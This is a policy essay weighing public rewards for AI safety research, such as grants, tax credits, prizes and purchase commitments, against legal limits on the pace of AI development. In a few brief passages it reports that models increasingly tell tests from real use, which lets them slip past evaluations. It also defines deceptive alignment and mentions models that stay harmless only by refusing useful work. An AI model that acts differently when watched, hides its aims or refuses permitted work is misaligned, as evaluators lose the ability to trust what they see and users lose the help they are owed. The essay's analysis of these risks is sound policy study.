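# Rewarding AI safety work or limiting the pace of AI development

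## What is the difference between rewarding safety work and slowing AI development?

Governments and private funders have two broad ways to lower the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. They can reward work that makes AI systems safer, or they can restrict by law how fast AI systems become more capable. The idea behind both is more than twenty years old, and it became an active political issue in 2026. In July, over a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to control the pace of development. In September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

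Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work that makes them less likely to cause serious harm, for example by shaping a system's goals, testing it for dangerous abilities, or examining how it reaches its outputs. Both need compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study and run their models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Few companies do this because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts.

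The two kinds of research are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents and also gives customers a better product. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. It also expects regulators to have great difficulty separating the parts, because companies know far more about their own work than regulators do.

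### Two rising quantities

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier" from its "safety range". The frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far, and the range is the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Rewarding safety work makes the range grow faster, while limiting development makes the frontier grow more slowly.

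Some invented numbers show how close the two policies are on paper. Suppose the frontier stands at 90 on some scale and rises 14 points a year, while the safety range stands at 100 and rises 10. The frontier gains 4 points a year on the range and passes it after two and a half years. In symbols, the time left is

T = (S − C) / (c − s),

where S and C are the present levels of safety and capability, and s and c are their yearly growth. A reward that lifts s from 10 to 12 stretches the time left to five years. So does a limit that cuts c from 14 to 12.

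Even here, the results differ in one respect, since after five years the frontier stands at 160 under the reward and 150 under the limit. The reward therefore gives people more capable AI in the meantime, but also a more powerful system when safety falls behind.

The larger differences come from side effects. If the rewarded research also speeds up capabilities by one point a year, the five years shrink to three and a third. If the limit deprives safety researchers of compute or new models to study, and s drops from 10 to 9, the five years also shrink to three and a third. Much of the dispute between supporters of the two policies is about which side effect is bigger.

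Carlsmith calls this a toy model. It leaves out that capability has many dimensions, that safety is a matter of probability with no sharp edge, and that no one can simply look up where the safety range ends. Carlsmith therefore adds a third factor, risk evaluation, and compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

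Current methods for measuring AI risks are weak. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. Poor measurement may also hold back safety research. AI systems increasingly help with AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that this help could speed up capability research more than safety research because progress in safety is harder to measure.

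### Why developers may spend too little on safety

Neither policy would be needed if developers already had enough incentive to keep the two quantities in step, but economic theory gives several reasons to doubt that they do.

The most familiar reason that developers have a weak incentive to prevent harm is that much of it falls on outsiders. Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision, such as the harm to others when a factory pollutes a river. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that someone uses to create fake sexual images of a real person. The harm falls on the victim and does not appear in the developer's accounts. The incentive weakens further when harm is spread thinly across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace.

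Safety research also benefits competitors. Once a company publishes a method for making models safer, rivals can use it without having paid for the failed attempts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies a standard finding about research to this case: companies probably do too little exploratory work when the costs come early and the benefits spread to others. This is the usual argument for public research grants. The problem is even larger for catastrophic risk, because everyone alive benefits from reducing it, whether or not they helped pay.

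Companies also gain an advantage by releasing a model first. A model costs a great deal to train but little to serve to one more customer, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists this cost structure among the market conditions that tend to discourage spending on safety. A company that delays a release for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes the result as a race in which firms gain from releasing early but do not bear all the harm if the product is dangerous.

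Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since releasing a harmful product can lose them their customers' trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition also spreads good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, and reports that those companies then became much more interested in those practices. He is describing his own company's influence, however, and competition can spread only the practices that recruits, customers or journalists notice. He also grants that commercial pressure towards carelessness is "very real".

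*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also finds mixed results, using a formal model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and bargain with the supplier over the access fee. Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its safety training helps every firm but the fees return only part of the gain. The model covers only low-impact errors. Market incentives look weaker for catastrophes, since most of the victims would not be customers and no company could pay for the damage.

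These arguments are theoretical. Direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking when the first *International AI Safety Report* came out, and the report based its concern on economic principles and evidence from other industries. A shortfall in safety spending is plausible, but its size is unknown.

These reasons support different remedies, though. Harm to outsiders is a reason to make developers pay for it or require them to prevent it. The benefit of research to competitors is a reason to subsidise it. A race between companies is a reason for a rule that binds them all at once, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. A grant to a university laboratory may produce a better safety test, but it doesn't give a company more time to run the test before a rival's launch.

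### The instruments

A reward is a payment or advantage that a funder gives for safety work: a grant, a tax credit, a prize, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, or public recognition. A limit is a binding rule that restricts how fast AI capabilities may grow. Limits vary in strength. Pacing slows capability growth to a chosen rate. Amodei states explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean an end to training or technical progress. A pause temporarily halts improvements to the most capable models.

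| Instrument | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Rewards for safety work | The kind of work |
| Pause on improving the most capable models | The pace |
| Cap on the compute that companies may use for capability research | The pace |
| Minimum share of compute that companies must spend on safety research | Both |
| Safety standards | The kind of work; the pace only as a side effect |
| Liability for harm | The kind of work; the pace only as a side effect |

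Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety work counts as both rewarding that work and slowing AI development, because a chip that runs safety experiments is not training a stronger model. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of 25 per cent as an example, after a trial at a much lower level.

Large enough rewards for safety work can also slow AI development by drawing scarce researchers away from capability work. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts this shift of effort as one form of slowing down, along with slowing progress in general and halting particular kinds of work until they are safe. A large enough change in either the amount of safety work or the pace of development will usually affect the other, so the table sorts instruments by which one they act on directly.

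A safety standard requires a developer to take certain precautions, or to show that a system passes some test, before going ahead. Liability requires a developer to pay for harm afterwards. People often mistake these measures for limits on the pace of development, but neither sets a speed. When safety research advances quickly, developers under a standard can pass the test sooner and so move faster, whereas a fixed limit on capability growth stays the same.

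Safety standards and liability can both still slow AI development, sometimes by a lot. A standard that no one knows how to meet is effectively a ban until someone works out how. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels raise spending on safety, but strict ones cut profits and might delay adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that because inventors capture only part of a breakthrough's social value, companies will attempt too few breakthroughs if liability law makes inventors pay for most of the damage.

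Rules can also unintentionally change the kind of work people do. Bryan and Teodoridis recall that American researchers were exploring dozens of nuclear reactor designs in the 1950s. The government subsidised the industry's research and its liability insurance, and from 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the world's nuclear power, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. A funder who decides early which safety research deserves a reward could make the same mistake.

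### Differential technological development

Both policies come from one proposal about the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might come to ruin. The proposal is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom wanted vaccines and sensors to arrive before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating machines before the machines themselves.

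The proposal grew out of Bostrom's view that it is probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least where development needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. Governments may still be able to influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first.

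Frontier AI only partly fits this reasoning. It has enormous commercial potential, but it also depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control, as Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). While this dependence lasts, a limit on AI is more practical than Bostrom's general argument suggests.

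In 2002, Bostrom did not include AI among the technologies to delay. He thought that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, sooner or later, and that getting it early would help against other threats such as nanotechnology. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the principle of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to the governance of AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord leaned towards speeding up protective technologies, because preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but developing protective technologies faster relative to dangerous ones may still lower the risk.

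In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. Their version concerns when technologies arrive relative to one another, and it also calls for speeding up safer substitutes. Their model case is climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over the ones they replace.

A recent offshoot, defensive acceleration, keeps mainly the part about speeding up protective technology. Its supporters would let AI advance under light regulation and focus on technologies that block its misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic that this would be enough on its own, because the defences would have to work in every field where an attacker could cause mass harm. An adequate defence against engineered viruses, for example, would not protect against other kinds of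 weapons. The paper also says the approach might avert some of the risks, which is a reason to fund defences without relying on them alone.

### What the choice turns on

Rewarding safety work and slowing AI development have a common origin, but how much a government should use each depends largely on what funding achieves. Some of the research that a funder rewards would have happened anyway, and some makes AI more capable as well as safer. There may also be too few people able to do the work, in which case a larger budget mostly raises their salaries.

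A year's delay is valuable for what researchers can learn in that time about making the next systems safe, so it helps much less if the relevant experiments require models that do not exist yet. Delay also postpones whatever good those systems would do. Carlsmith argues for comparing how much each additional year of delay would reduce the risk with what would be lost by waiting that year.

Competition complicates both policies. A developer that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up, and a country that restrains its own companies may let another country's companies take the lead. Safety research spreads more easily than limits do, because a published method can help even a developer that would never have agreed to a limit, provided the developer uses it.

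A government has to choose before it knows how soon dangerous systems will arrive or how much harm they would do. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A useless grant wastes its budget, while an unnecessary limit delays medicines and other benefits for everyone. If a limit comes too late, what it was meant to protect may already be lost.

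## How can governments and funders reward safety work, and why do some prefer this to limits?

Rewards for safety work differ mainly in when the money arrives. A research grant, a form of what economists call push funding, pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. A prize, a form of pull funding, pays only for a result. If the research fails, the funder loses money under a grant and the researchers lose it under a prize.

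| Reward | Who pays | When | What the recipient must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant or free compute | Government, foundation or AI company | Before or during the work | A convincing proposal |
| Tax credit for safety research | Government | After the spending | Records of qualifying expenses |
| Tax credit for buyers of certified systems | Government | After the purchase | A safety certificate for the product |
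| Government purchasing preference | Government | When it awards contracts | Evidence of good safety practice |
| Prize | Government or foundation | After success | A result that meets the stated terms |
| Purchase promise | Government or foundation | On delivery, under a promise made before the product exists | A product that meets the specification |
| Licence fees for safety patents | Other developers | While they use the method | A patent |
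| Public recognition | Nobody, apart from running costs | After success | An achievement that the judges accept |

### Grants and free compute

Most of the money now available for safety research comes as grants, and private foundations appear to supply most of it. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to act reliably as people intend).

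Other foundations are growing quickly too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of philanthropic funders, lists eleven. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.8 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

The digest forecasts that $250 million of this will come from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's AI resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba described its plans in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Only part of that money is for making AI models safer, since the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead", without saying how it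 will divide the sum.

Government programmes with published budgets are much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get advice from the institute's researchers and computing credits. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several foundations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but the institute now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, and such unpredictable funding makes it hard for researchers to build a laboratory around it.

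UK AISI's smaller *AISI Challenge Fund* offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and tells applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. The condition is sensible, but applicants can easily claim to meet it, and funders can rarely check whether they do.

In the United States, the main new programme is AI Forge, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) invites university teams to work on 15 research challenges in three areas: understanding how AI systems reach their outputs, keeping their behaviour within known bounds, and making them withstand deliberate attack. The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months. They have not announced a budget, so nobody can yet compare the programme with the foundations' spending.

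AI companies also reward outside researchers directly, often with resources that universities cannot easily buy. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, combines a stipend with access to the company's models and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This support makes experiments possible, but it can leave researchers dependent on the company whose products they study.

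All grants need someone to choose among the proposals. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, not money.

### Tax credits

A tax credit avoids that bottleneck because companies choose the projects themselves and the government pays a fixed share of the cost. Two law professors, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, make the fullest proposal in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Their plan combines a credit for safety research, a credit for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to reclaim tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

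According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki's review of the 2025 draft, qualifying expenses would include alignment research, tests against deliberate attacks, tools for interpreting a model's decisions, and staff training in secure design. A company could receive a credit, deduct its safety investments sooner, or get a direct subsidy. If its product later caused a serious safety failure, it would have to repay the benefit and could face a tax surcharge for risks it should have prevented. The plan is therefore partly a penalty, and the threat of repayment may make a company more careful with ordinary products. But it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway.

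Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a simpler version with a definite rate. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a developer would get a credit of 25 per cent on qualifying research. In return it would have to:

- spend more on such research than in the previous year
- publish the findings, apart from details that would create security risks
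- maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages risks as its models improve

The credit would expire after ten years, which would give Congress a natural time to review it. The group pitched it to Republicans for the 2025 budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). A year later, Arbel was still arguing for a safety credit as a new idea.

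The value of such a credit depends heavily on its wording. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's own explanation of the plan, Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying research. An ordinary tax credit for a quarter of that research spending would cut the developer's tax bill by $10 million. Haykel instead treats the $10 million as tax-free income, which at the federal rate of 21 per cent saves only $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of the research budget.

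The rule that spending must rise also has an odd effect, because in Haykel's example the credit applies to the full $40 million, not just to the increase. A developer that spent $39 million the year before would qualify for the whole benefit by adding $1 million, while one that kept its budget at $40 million would get nothing. The cheapest way to collect the credit every year is to raise spending very slightly each time. A credit on the increase alone would remove this loophole and cost the government much less, but it would do less for a company that already has a large safety programme.

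An income tax credit is also worthless to a company that makes a loss and so owes no income tax. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell the credit.

Tax officials would have to decide what counts as safety research, and Narotzki points out that they may lack the expertise. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want to start with broad categories of expense that an auditor can verify, then refine them as the field matures. Tax authorities have experience checking claims for research credits, an advantage that the earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025), also stresses. But they have mostly had to decide whether something is research at all, and separating safety research from other AI research is harder.

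### Rewards through customers and competitors

Governments can also make safe products more profitable. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes a tax credit for people and businesses that subscribe to AI services with a safety certificate, for example 10 per cent on each token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge customers. Foreign developers would also need the certificate to compete for American customers on equal terms. Arbel cites the precedent of the tax advantage for energy-efficient products, which led Korean appliance makers and Japanese car makers to redesign what they sold in the United States.

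Energy use is much easier to certify than AI safety, because any competent laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses. Arbel wants AI certificates to cover resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, but no existing test can reliably rule this out. Arbel proposes starting with simpler requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Early certificates would therefore reward protection against familiar failures but provide little assurance against the worst ones.

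The government is a large customer. Arbel suggests an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with strong safety records priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. Arbel cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War to show how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. The government could use that leverage to promote safety, but an administration with other priorities could use it to pursue them instead.

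Patents could make competitors pay for safety methods they can now copy for free. Arbel proposes that inventors receive modest royalties but be required to license their methods to everyone on fair and equal terms. This would give companies a reason to publish. It would also make safer methods more expensive to use, which is a drawback when the aim is for every developer to adopt them. Patent holders may also struggle to find out what rivals do in training.

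### Prizes, purchase promises and honours

Pull funding, such as prizes, is rare in AI safety. *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* (2026), an essay on how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money, points out that the vast majority of philanthropic money is push funding. Prizes suit a funder who cannot tell which research team is best, because anyone can compete and the funder pays only for success.

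A purchase promise, or advance market commitment, goes further by guaranteeing demand. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries if they met set standards. By 2020 these vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Few such commitments have followed. The institute blames their high price, the time needed to design them and the shortage of organisations able to run them.

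Both instruments require a funder to describe success in advance, so Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (2026), considers them most promising for hardware that verifies how companies use their compute. One candidate is a device that converts a data centre so that it can run AI models but not train them. A funder could specify the device's cost and quality, then offer a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number. The device would also help governments enforce a limit on AI development. Delaney is pessimistic about prizes for alignment research because nobody can yet describe a full solution.

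Funders could reduce this difficulty by rewarding smaller steps. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, propose that the European Union pay developers of generative AI for reaching milestones. They would measure other aspects of performance alongside safety. Otherwise, a developer could win with a model that is harmless only because it refuses to do anything useful.

Public recognition is the cheapest reward. Arbel suggests a public ranking of who solves recognised safety problems first, and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety methods or tools. The medal is modelled on the Baldrige Award, an American prize for quality management that carries no money. A study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace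 safety programme that gives participating sites a flag to display. Injury rates at those sites are about half the industry average, but careful employers are probably more likely to join, so the flag may explain little of the difference.

Arbel argues that companies cannot easily fake their way to the top of a public ranking, but this holds only if the ranking measures safety. Arbel concedes in the same essay that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a ranking based on those tests could put the most capable model first instead of the safest.

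### What the market already rewards

Some of these incentives exist without any government programme, but they are uneven, as the car industry shows. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from them. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let other manufacturers use the design, and built one of the industry's best-known brands on its reputation for safety. But a seat belt mainly protects the person who buys the car. Customers have less reason to pay extra for protection against an AI disaster that would affect everyone.

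Anthropic's founders hoped to create a similar effect, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". A company attracts recruits and customers with responsible practices, which rivals then copy. It also publishes safety methods that others can adopt and gives the public better information about risks. The name can mislead, because the idea is not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei admits that although a leading company can influence others more, being ahead speeds up the whole field. The reward for careful behaviour therefore depends partly on taking part in the race that makes care necessary.

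In Tsoy's model of the AI market, customers can reward safety even when a developer bears none of the cost of accidents, because firms will pay more for access to a safer system.

The model also makes it possible to compare subsidies with fines. When the firms do some safety training of their own, the total amount of training data behind each firm's system is

n = (βAb / λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

Here λ is the firm's cost for each additional piece of data, b reflects how expensive accidents are, A is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents become rarer as the amount of data grows. A subsidy lowers λ and a fine raises b. A subsidy that covers a quarter of the cost of data has the same effect on n as a fine that makes accidents a third more expensive. If β is, for illustration, 0.5, either policy increases the amount of data by about 21 per cent and reduces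 accidents by about 9 per cent.

Tsoy finds that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the government's expense, whereas audits and fines need no subsidy budget but reduce the profits from using AI.

A subsidy must also go to the right company. If the firms already train their systems for safety, they cut their own safety work by as much as the supplier's extra work helps them. Paying the supplier then doesn't change the total level of safety until the supplier's work alone exceeds what the firms would have achieved. If the firms do no safety training, only a subsidy to the supplier helps, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. These results assume that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and the model leaves out catastrophes.

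### The case for rewards over limits

Rewards don't require agreement among rivals. A company can accept a grant or claim a tax credit whatever its competitors do, without falling behind them. This matters a great deal to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, because American policymakers tend to see AI as a race with China and to reject rules that would slow only American companies. A tax credit makes safety research more profitable without making capability research less profitable.

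For the same reason, rewards do not postpone the benefits of AI. Their supporters only have to justify the budget cost. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, the public still gets more reliable software.

Rewards also make use of knowledge that regulators lack. Engineers inside an AI company know which tests their colleagues skipped and which warning signs nobody has followed up. Regulators can't write a rule about a problem they have never heard of, but a safety budget lets the engineers who know about the problem work on it. Arbel adds that every American AI company has staff who want to take more care, and rewards would strengthen their position.

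Arbel hopes this would change company culture, and points to nuclear power, where the industry set up its own body to promote safety after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, before regulators had codified the same norms. The example shows that a safety culture can develop before rules require it. But a frightening accident prompted the change, and Arbel offers no comparable case in which a subsidy did.

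The political argument for rewards is that they are easier to pass than limits, because no legislator has to vote to restrict American companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for removing barriers to AI development, but also for a government research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which became AI Forge (DARPA, 2026). A government hostile to regulation was thus willing to fund safety research. However, Arbel made the political argument in April 2026, several months before the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, and the gap in political support between rewards and limits may have narrowed since.

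Rewards are probably also easier to undo than limits. Arbel notes that a government could cut its support if AI progress stalled and increase it if progress continued. An expiry date makes support easier to end, although companies that receive a tax credit have a strong incentive to lobby for its renewal.

Perhaps the strongest argument for rewards is that they can produce the methods that later rules would require. A law cannot usefully require a safety technique that nobody has invented. Volvo introduced its seat belt nine years before federal law required belts in new cars, and Arbel thinks AI still lacks an equivalent. Once some companies have adopted a good method, courts can treat it as part of the "reasonable care" that negligence law requires of other companies. On this view, a government that wants strict safety standards in five years should start paying for research now.

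Rewards and limits are legally compatible, so a government can use both. Arbel says rewards "foreclose nothing", and has also argued in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, for giving the government the right to pause AI. But legislators who have just passed a generous tax credit may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

A common objection is that companies able to spend billions on data centres do not need public money for safety research. Arbel replies that the problem is how companies allocate their money, not how much they have. Drug companies were already rich when the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 used tax credits to draw them towards rare diseases. OpenAI had plenty of capital when, by Arbel's account, it gave its safety team 1 to 2 per cent of its compute after promising 20 per cent. A credit can be small relative to a company's whole budget and still work if it changes how a research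 director assigns the next team of engineers or batch of chips.

The reply is sound only when the choice is close. With a true 25 per cent credit, a $40 million safety project costs the company $30 million. The $10 million saving may decide the matter when the alternative is a slightly better product. It is unlikely to change the director's mind if the same engineers and chips could put the company ahead of its rivals and bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

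## How much safety does the money buy?

Whether a reward for safety work is worth its cost depends on how much danger the extra research removes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses standard cost-benefit methods to work out a budget. He considers only the risk that AI kills everyone, and his main calculation counts only people alive today.

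### Jones's rule

Imagine a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The probability of catastrophe is δ(x), which falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of life is worth V, and the factor β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the benefit of consumption. At the best x, another dollar of spending costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival:

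u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, so that η = −δ′(x)x/δ(x). Replacing −δ′(x) with ηδ/x and rearranging gives x/c on the left. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), and the rule becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c).

The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk and the value of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumed $56,000 in 2023, so the value of life is about 180. For the other two, Jones uses a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of 0.01:

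0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

An effectiveness of 0.01 is modest, since doubling the budget would cut a 1 per cent risk only to about 0.993 per cent. But 0.01 is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. With an effectiveness of 0.001 the result is 0.18 per cent, and with 0.1 it is 18 per cent.

Jones then lets the effectiveness of spending vary with the amount spent. In the baseline case, half of the 1 per cent risk remains however much is spent, a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and the danger arrives after ten years. The best budget is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the whole decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

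Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Gilson puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The foundations in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

These budgets depend heavily on how much of the reducible risk a year's GDP spent on safety would remove. If it removed a fifth instead of half, the best budget would drop to 7.2 per cent, and if it removed a tenth, to zero. Jones has no data on this fraction, and in the simulations every value between 0 and 99 per cent is equally likely.

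The larger budgets also appear to rest on a units error. At Jones's figure of $85,000 of GDP per person, spending 15.8 per cent for ten years costs each American about $134,000. That lowers risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to use years of consumption for the value of life but ten-year periods for the cost, so it counts a decade of spending as one year's. With both in ten-year periods, the value of life is 18 periods of consumption, not 180. The best budget in the baseline case is then zero, and the simple rule gives 0.18 per cent of GDP a year for a ten-year programme.

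Safety research may still be a good investment. Jones's curve starts from a guess about what an entire year's GDP would buy, so it is a poor guide to the value of the next billion dollars. A modest programme needs to achieve much less to be worth funding. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million per life, a billion-dollar programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million.

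Nobody has measured whether any programme does that. The available evidence is about whether a reward produces more research and whether the research makes AI safer, which are earlier steps.

### How much of the work is new

Additionality is the share of rewarded work that would not have happened without the reward. The best evidence on it comes from ordinary tax credits for research and development. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, conclude from many studies that when a credit lowers the cost of research by 10 per cent, companies eventually do at least 10 per cent more of it (an elasticity of one or more). Patents, productivity and jobs also seem to rise after such tax changes, so at least part of the increase is real.

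Suppose AI companies spend $100 million on safety research and the government introduces a 20 per cent credit. With an elasticity of one, spending rises to $120 million. The government pays 20 per cent of that, or $24 million, and gets $20 million of additional work. Only a sixth of the rewarded work is new, because the companies would have spent the other $100 million anyway.

| Assumption | Spending that companies report | Cost to the government | Additional work |
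|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1 | $120m | $24m | $20m |
| Elasticity of 1, a quarter of the increase relabelled | $120m | $24m | $15m |
| Elasticity of 2.6 | $152m | $30m | $52m |
| Elasticity of 1, credit on the increase only | $120m | $4m | $20m |

Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 2.6 in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* by comparing British companies just above and below a size limit for more generous tax relief. They think the response was so strong because these were smaller firms. A start-up that sells safety tests might respond similarly. The largest AI developers can already raise money for nearly any project they want, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to them, and even that may be too high.

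In the first row of the table, each public dollar spent on the credit buys 83 cents of new work. A grant programme does better if more than 83 per cent of its money goes to research that would not otherwise happen. This seems plausible for a university group with no other funding, but much less so for a company that was going to run the experiment anyway.

The second row allows for relabelling, where a company calls its existing expenses research to collect the reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a Chinese programme that cut the tax rate of companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of revenue. Many companies reported a share at or just above the threshold. Their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, which suggests that some had reclassified those costs as research. Chen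 and colleagues estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research spending.

That figure covers all reported research, while the table applies a quarter only to the increase. The Chinese programme also gave companies an unusually strong reason to cheat, because a small change in reported research could lower the tax on their entire profit.

Governments can badly underestimate such problems. Britain's tax authority had put error and fraud in its research tax relief for small companies at 5.5 per cent for 2020–21. After it began auditing claims at random, it raised the estimate to 24.4 per cent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). Much of this was honest error rather than fraud, but the government loses the money either way.

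A company could relabel work as safety research more easily than as ordinary research, because it could move a real project from one category to another without inventing any research. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a credit that covers eight areas, including data privacy and "effective human-AI interaction". Developers already work on both to sell their products.

### The Orphan Drug Act

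Arbel models the safety credit on the Orphan Drug Act. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the decades after the Act passed, and Arbel says it created a category of medicine that the market had effectively abandoned.

The tax credit does not account for all of the approvals. Medical advances would have produced some of the drugs anyway. The act also protects a successful drug from competing versions for seven years, which can be worth far more than the credit. A safety credit alone would not include similar protection.

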